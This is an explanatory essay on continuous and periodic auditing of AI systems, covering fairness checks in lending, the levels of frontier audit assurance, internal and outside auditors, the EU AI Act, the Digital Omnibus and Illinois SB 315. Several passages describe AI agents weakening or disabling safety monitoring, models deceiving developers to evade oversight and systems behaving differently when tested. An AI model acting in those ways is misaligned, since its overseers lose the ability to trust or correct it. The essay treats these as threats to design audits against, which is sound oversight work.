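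Nobody in that experiment was trying to cheat, but a company that knows the auditors' metric could get the same result on purpose, and a metric that runs constantly gives it constant feedback. But continuous checks on real decisions make it harder to cheat by behaving differently under test conditions, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in an example Vadlamani and colleagues mention. The system has no separate test conditions to recognise.

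The same researchers describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS gave Black defendants more false positives. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning a given score corresponded to the same risk in each group. An audit with a later tool confirmed both claims. More frequent measurement would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what to measure.

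Another difficulty is that defaults take months to appear, so an equal-opportunity check always describes the model as it was some time ago. The lender also never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid. Approval rates can be checked right away, largely because that check doesn't depend on who deserved a loan.

Automated checks also miss harms that nobody chose to measure. A lender could approve two groups at equal rates but charge one of them higher interest, and a test of approval rates would not detect the difference. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, note that testing a system against its developers' own definition of quality cannot reveal blind spots in its design. They suggest that auditors make the developers argue why the system is good enough, then challenge that argument and add tests of their own. People have to do this work, and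 it is slow, so a periodic audit suits it better than an automated one.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

In the lending example, a lender that handles 100 pairs a day reaches 298 pairs in three days. A lender that handles ten a week needs about seven months, which is not much better than a yearly audit. By the time the alarm comes, either lender's model has turned down about 30 applicants from group B whom it would have approved at group A's rate.

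Detection takes longer if the norm allows some difference. With a permitted gap of five points, the multiplier becomes 1 + λ(d − 0.05), and catching the same model, with rates of 60% and 50%, takes about 1,200 pairs when λ is 0.1. The small lender would need more than two years to collect that many, and no audit schedule can make up for the shortage of data.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues found the same problem with gaps near their five-point limit. For two models with equal-opportunity gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points, the sequential audit ended without a verdict in 80% and 70% of runs. An audit with a fixed sample of 3,362 people was right every time, but the comparison favors the fixed audit because those people were the entire pool the researchers had used to calculate the right answer. By contrast, the sequential audit needed only about 200 people to reject the models with a 17-point gap in overall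 rates, and it was right in every run.

An early alarm also has to lead to action. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that a company correcting a live system has no time to retrain the whole model. If an update caused the problem, the company can usually restore the previous version. If the applicants have changed, earlier versions may not work well either, and the lender may have to send decisions to its staff while it works out what to do. Detecting a problem in three days helps little if the lender takes three months to decide how to respond, or if staff miss the warning among too many other alarms.

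### Matching the checks to the rate of change

The four claims are true of only some parts of an AI system, so it makes sense to combine audit schedules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture in depth once or twice a year. A new release, a large training run or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Automated checks would run continuously on what changes fastest, including the deployed model's behaviour, its configuration and how people use it.

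This division fits the evidence on detection fairly well, since software can follow a model's behaviour hour by hour but not a company's safety culture. The event-triggered reviews depend on the company reporting its changes, and the continuous checks provide some protection if it does not.

Brundage and colleagues also want certificates to lapse when the conditions they depend on change. Each certificate would list those conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. After a material change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until auditors had reviewed it. Otherwise, they warn, an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. There is a partial precedent in information security, where certified organisations must keep their controls working and correct weaknesses as conditions change. For AI companies, Brundage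 and colleagues place automatic lapsing at the third of their four assurance levels, which they describe as not yet feasible.

The hardest part is deciding which changes are material. Financial auditors have materiality thresholds, but Brundage and colleagues admit that there is no consensus on how large a change to an AI system should trigger recertification. If the threshold is too low, certificates lapse constantly and people stop paying attention, while a threshold that is too high can leave a certificate in force after it no longer describes the system.

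The betting test of Richter and colleagues ignores changes below a set tolerance. In one experiment, they set it at the difference that appears when the same model uses different sampling settings, which control how randomly it picks its words. That is a sensible minimum, but the test still flagged all five versions of Llama 3 that they had fine-tuned on other tasks. A certificate tied to this tolerance could lapse with almost every update, including harmless ones. Justifying a looser tolerance would require evidence about how much extra toxicity causes harm, which a test for change cannot provide.

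## Who runs the audit, and what the law requires

A continuous audit needs a permanent connection to the system, and a company will more readily give one to its own auditors than to outsiders. The 2022 paper that defined continuous AI auditing therefore predicted that it would suit internal audit best, at least at first. For companies that build the most capable models, the connection is also a security risk, because someone could use it to copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and then run the model without the developer's safeguards.

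### Internal auditors and outside auditors

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compared ways to organise internal audit at such companies. They argue from auditing standards and published cases, and did not test any of these options in a company. They expect continuous auditing to give earlier warning of problems. They also expect it to save engineers time, because software collects the logs and reports that auditors would otherwise request. But the company has to build and maintain the monitoring, find auditors with technical skills that audit teams often lack, and protect a large volume of sensitive data. They consider continuous auditing the most technically demanding and least mature of the audit schedules they compare.

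They recommend continuous checks mainly for the systems around a model, such as access controls and logging. These checks are close to what accountants already do because they involve yes-or-no questions, such as whether a former employee can still access the weights. A yearly governance review can't replace them because it can miss a technical failure. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit reporting company. In 2017 attackers exploited known weaknesses that Equifax had not patched, although it had risk registers and written incident-response policies. Software could have compared the list of known weaknesses with the installed patches every day.

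Internal auditors report to the board, so the board can use their work to check whether managers follow the safety rules, but a customer or regulator who distrusts the board has less reason to rely on it. Brundage and colleagues therefore consider internal audit, on its own, too dependent on the company to give credible assurance. Gomez and colleagues concede that outsiders may see it as "marking one's own homework". They prefer a mixed arrangement, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists and the most sensitive material stays with the internal team.

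METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a sabotage risk report by the AI company Anthropic in roughly this way. It relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. This protects secrets, but METR had to trust the company's staff about what the evidence shows. A mixed arrangement could suit continuous auditing if the outside auditor sets the tests and can pull raw records at random, because an auditor who gets only a monthly summary of alarms sees only what the company decides to pass on.

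Outside auditors also depend on the company, since it usually chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues want payment never to depend on the result, but they admit that an auditor may still hope for more work. Other fields treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor would need more than ten clients to stay below 10%, even if they all paid the same, and there are few frontier AI companies. Continuous auditing probably increases this dependence, because losing a client that pays every year costs an auditor more than losing one that wanted a single review.

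### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, which differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's unverified claims. They describe their cost figures as rough estimates.

| Level | What the auditor does | Continuous monitoring | Estimated cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Tests one system for weeks or a few months, relying heavily on the company's statements | None | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible now |
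| 2, moderate | Spends months on systems and company practices, relying mostly on direct evidence | Some, to confirm that the tested models are the ones in use | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Stays for several years and may examine anything | Extensive, covering model behaviour, releases and computing use | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Looks for deliberate deception, including through unannounced inspections | All systems that affect risk, with records that reveal tampering | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

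At level 1, a company could show the auditor a well-behaved version of a model and release a different one. Level 2 monitoring is meant to prevent this by using a statistical signature to confirm that the released model matches the audited one. The work resembles continuous auditing as accountants know it only at level 3, where Brundage and colleagues also want someone other than the audited company to fund the audit.

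They report examples only for level 1. Their target date for level 2 has passed, but that is not evidence that anyone has carried out such an audit. The date was a forecast of when the methods could be ready, and it assumed investment in standard methods and in protecting companies' secrets. The dates for levels 3 and 4 depended on large investments starting soon.

### Who audits the automated auditor

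If people can't trust an opaque AI system without an audit, they may not trust automated auditing software either. Somebody would have to audit that software, then the tools used to audit it, and so on without end. The 2022 paper raised this objection, and Gomez and colleagues list it among the drawbacks. Those who reply to it all look for a point where the chain of audits can reasonably stop.

One way to make audit checks verifiable is to keep them simple and open. A person can read a short program that compares two approval rates and tell whether it is correct. This works for the lending example from the previous section, but not when a language model judges a chatbot's answers, because the judge is as opaque as the chatbot.

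Another option is to have an outside body certify auditing products, so that each company doesn't have to examine them from scratch. Companies can also adapt the "three lines of defence" from risk management, in which managers run the controls, a risk department oversees them and internal auditors check both. In 2021, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues found the same regress in impact assessments. They argued that it ends when a legitimate outside forum can demand answers from the company, and that more checking can't end it.

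Accountants faced a similar problem after the Enron scandal, when the public stopped trusting auditors. In *Restoring auditor credibility* (2004), Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi proposed a separate log of what auditors do, including their dealings with management and their choice of tests. A third party would control the log, and nobody could edit it.

Most of these safeguards assume that the threat comes from careless or dishonest people. An AI agent that can run commands may be able to change the checks itself, and in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened its safety monitoring. Several of the replies then fail:

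- A simple check is as easy to switch off as a complicated one.
- A certificate describes the software as the certifier examined it, so somebody outside the system has to keep comparing the running copy with the certified one.
- Three lines of defence are worth little more than one if all three read the same altered log.
- An outside forum will get wrong answers unless it can also obtain evidence that the system could not reach.

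The separate log is the most reliable, as long as the audited system cannot write to it or stop records from reaching it undetected. Even then, it will preserve any entry that the system falsified before sending.

Siemens's auditing software could read the company's business system but not change it. Software that audits AI agents needs the same restriction, and the agents must have no permission to change the auditing software, its thresholds or its log. The auditor can also plant a known violation from time to time, as the hospital researchers did with errors in purchasing records. If no alarm follows, the check is broken. One planted case a week would expose a disabled check within about a week, unless the system had learned to recognise planted cases. At level 4, Brundage and colleagues also have specialists attack the verification tools.

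Automating audits could also reduce human oversight, a central principle of AI ethics. According to the 2022 paper, well-designed software could instead increase oversight by doing the mechanical work and leaving auditors more time for interpretation and judgement. That is plausible, but it depends on how the saved time is used. The company may employ fewer auditors, or the auditors may spend the time checking false alarms. Auditors should at least keep examining some cases that the software passed, because otherwise they oversee only the cases it flags.

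### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. Article 72 requires the provider of such a system to carry out post-market monitoring. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Throughout the system's lifetime, the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance to evaluate its "continuous compliance" with the Act.

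Gomez and colleagues say that continuous auditing fits this duty, and the same software could serve both purposes. But Article 72 does not require an independent audit. The provider writes the plan, gathers the data and judges the results, so this is continuous monitoring by management. The article also does not specify how often the provider must measure anything. It uses "continuous" to describe compliance, and requires only that the monitoring be proportionate to the technology and its risks. A provider that tested a slow-changing system every three months could reasonably argue that it had complied.

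The Act's logging rules would help an auditor more. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a company keeps them only for the minimum, an auditor who comes once a year will find half the year's logs gone. Copying the logs as they are created would avoid this.

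A substantial modification triggers a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A model can therefore retrain every night without a new assessment, as long as the resulting changes stay within those the provider documented. Continuous checks are well suited to detecting changes outside that range, but the Act leaves this detection to the provider.

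For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring and credit, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, are involved only for some of the biometric systems on that list, a category that includes facial recognition. Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, then periodically audits the quality management and may retest the AI system during those audits. The annex sets no interval for the audits. So under the Act, most high-risk systems get continuous checks only from their own providers, and a few get periodic independent checks.

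### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, was also supposed to adopt a binding template for post-market monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. Its November 2025 proposal dropped the binding template, a change that a summary from the Council of the European Union presents as "more flexibility" for providers. The Omnibus then removed the Commission's power to adopt such a template. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first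 high-risk requirements apply. Providers can fit the plan to their own organisation, but outsiders will find it harder to compare plans.

It is less clear when Article 72 starts to apply. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 72 is in a later chapter. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, providers of AI in certain regulated products have therefore had to monitor it since 2 August 2026. That is consistent with the dates as written, but it is hard to see what the duty would cover, because the postponed sections contain both the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements it has to meet.

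The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply, until their design changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) A credit model launched in 2026 could therefore stay outside the Act for years, and the provider knows best whether its design has changed. An independent record of versions would let an authority check for such changes.

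The Omnibus gives outside auditors one possible role. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises many of the AI systems that are built on their provider's own general-purpose model. It can order a company to give access to a system and to keep data, and it can appoint independent auditors to help monitor compliance. It could presumably ask these auditors to run continuous checks, but it isn't required to.

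### Laws built on yearly audits

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit firm must not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditors examine, among other things, how the platform assesses and reduces the risks it creates for society. Under the Omnibus, these risk assessments and audits are the starting point for assessing AI built into such a platform, but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act.

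A recommendation model that retrains every night goes through about 365 versions between yearly audits. If software records each version along with a few risk measures, auditors can pick out the worst days and study them. Otherwise, they depend on the platform's account of what happened between audits.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. California and New York had already passed safety and transparency laws, but those laws didn't require audits (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

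From 1 January 2028, these developers must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer still picks the auditor, who may therefore hope to be rehired. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's safety and transparency rules, which include publishing and following a safety framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for even the smallest company covered.

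Between audits, large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows that the risk of catastrophe is materially higher. However, if a model succeeds in disabling the monitoring, the developer may not notice the incident and so could not report it.

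Continuous evidence would be most useful for tracking changes to models. Developers must publish a report whenever they release a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, but each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial. An auditor with a tamper-evident list of every released version could compare it with the published reports and ask about any version without one.

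SB 315 gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which would probably include such a list if the developer kept one. But the developer may forbid the auditor to copy or remove anything and require it to work on the developer's premises. A permanent feed to the auditor's computers would therefore need the developer's consent. The auditor could instead run the software on the developer's premises, but the software would need protection from the developer's staff and from any AI agents with access to the same machines.
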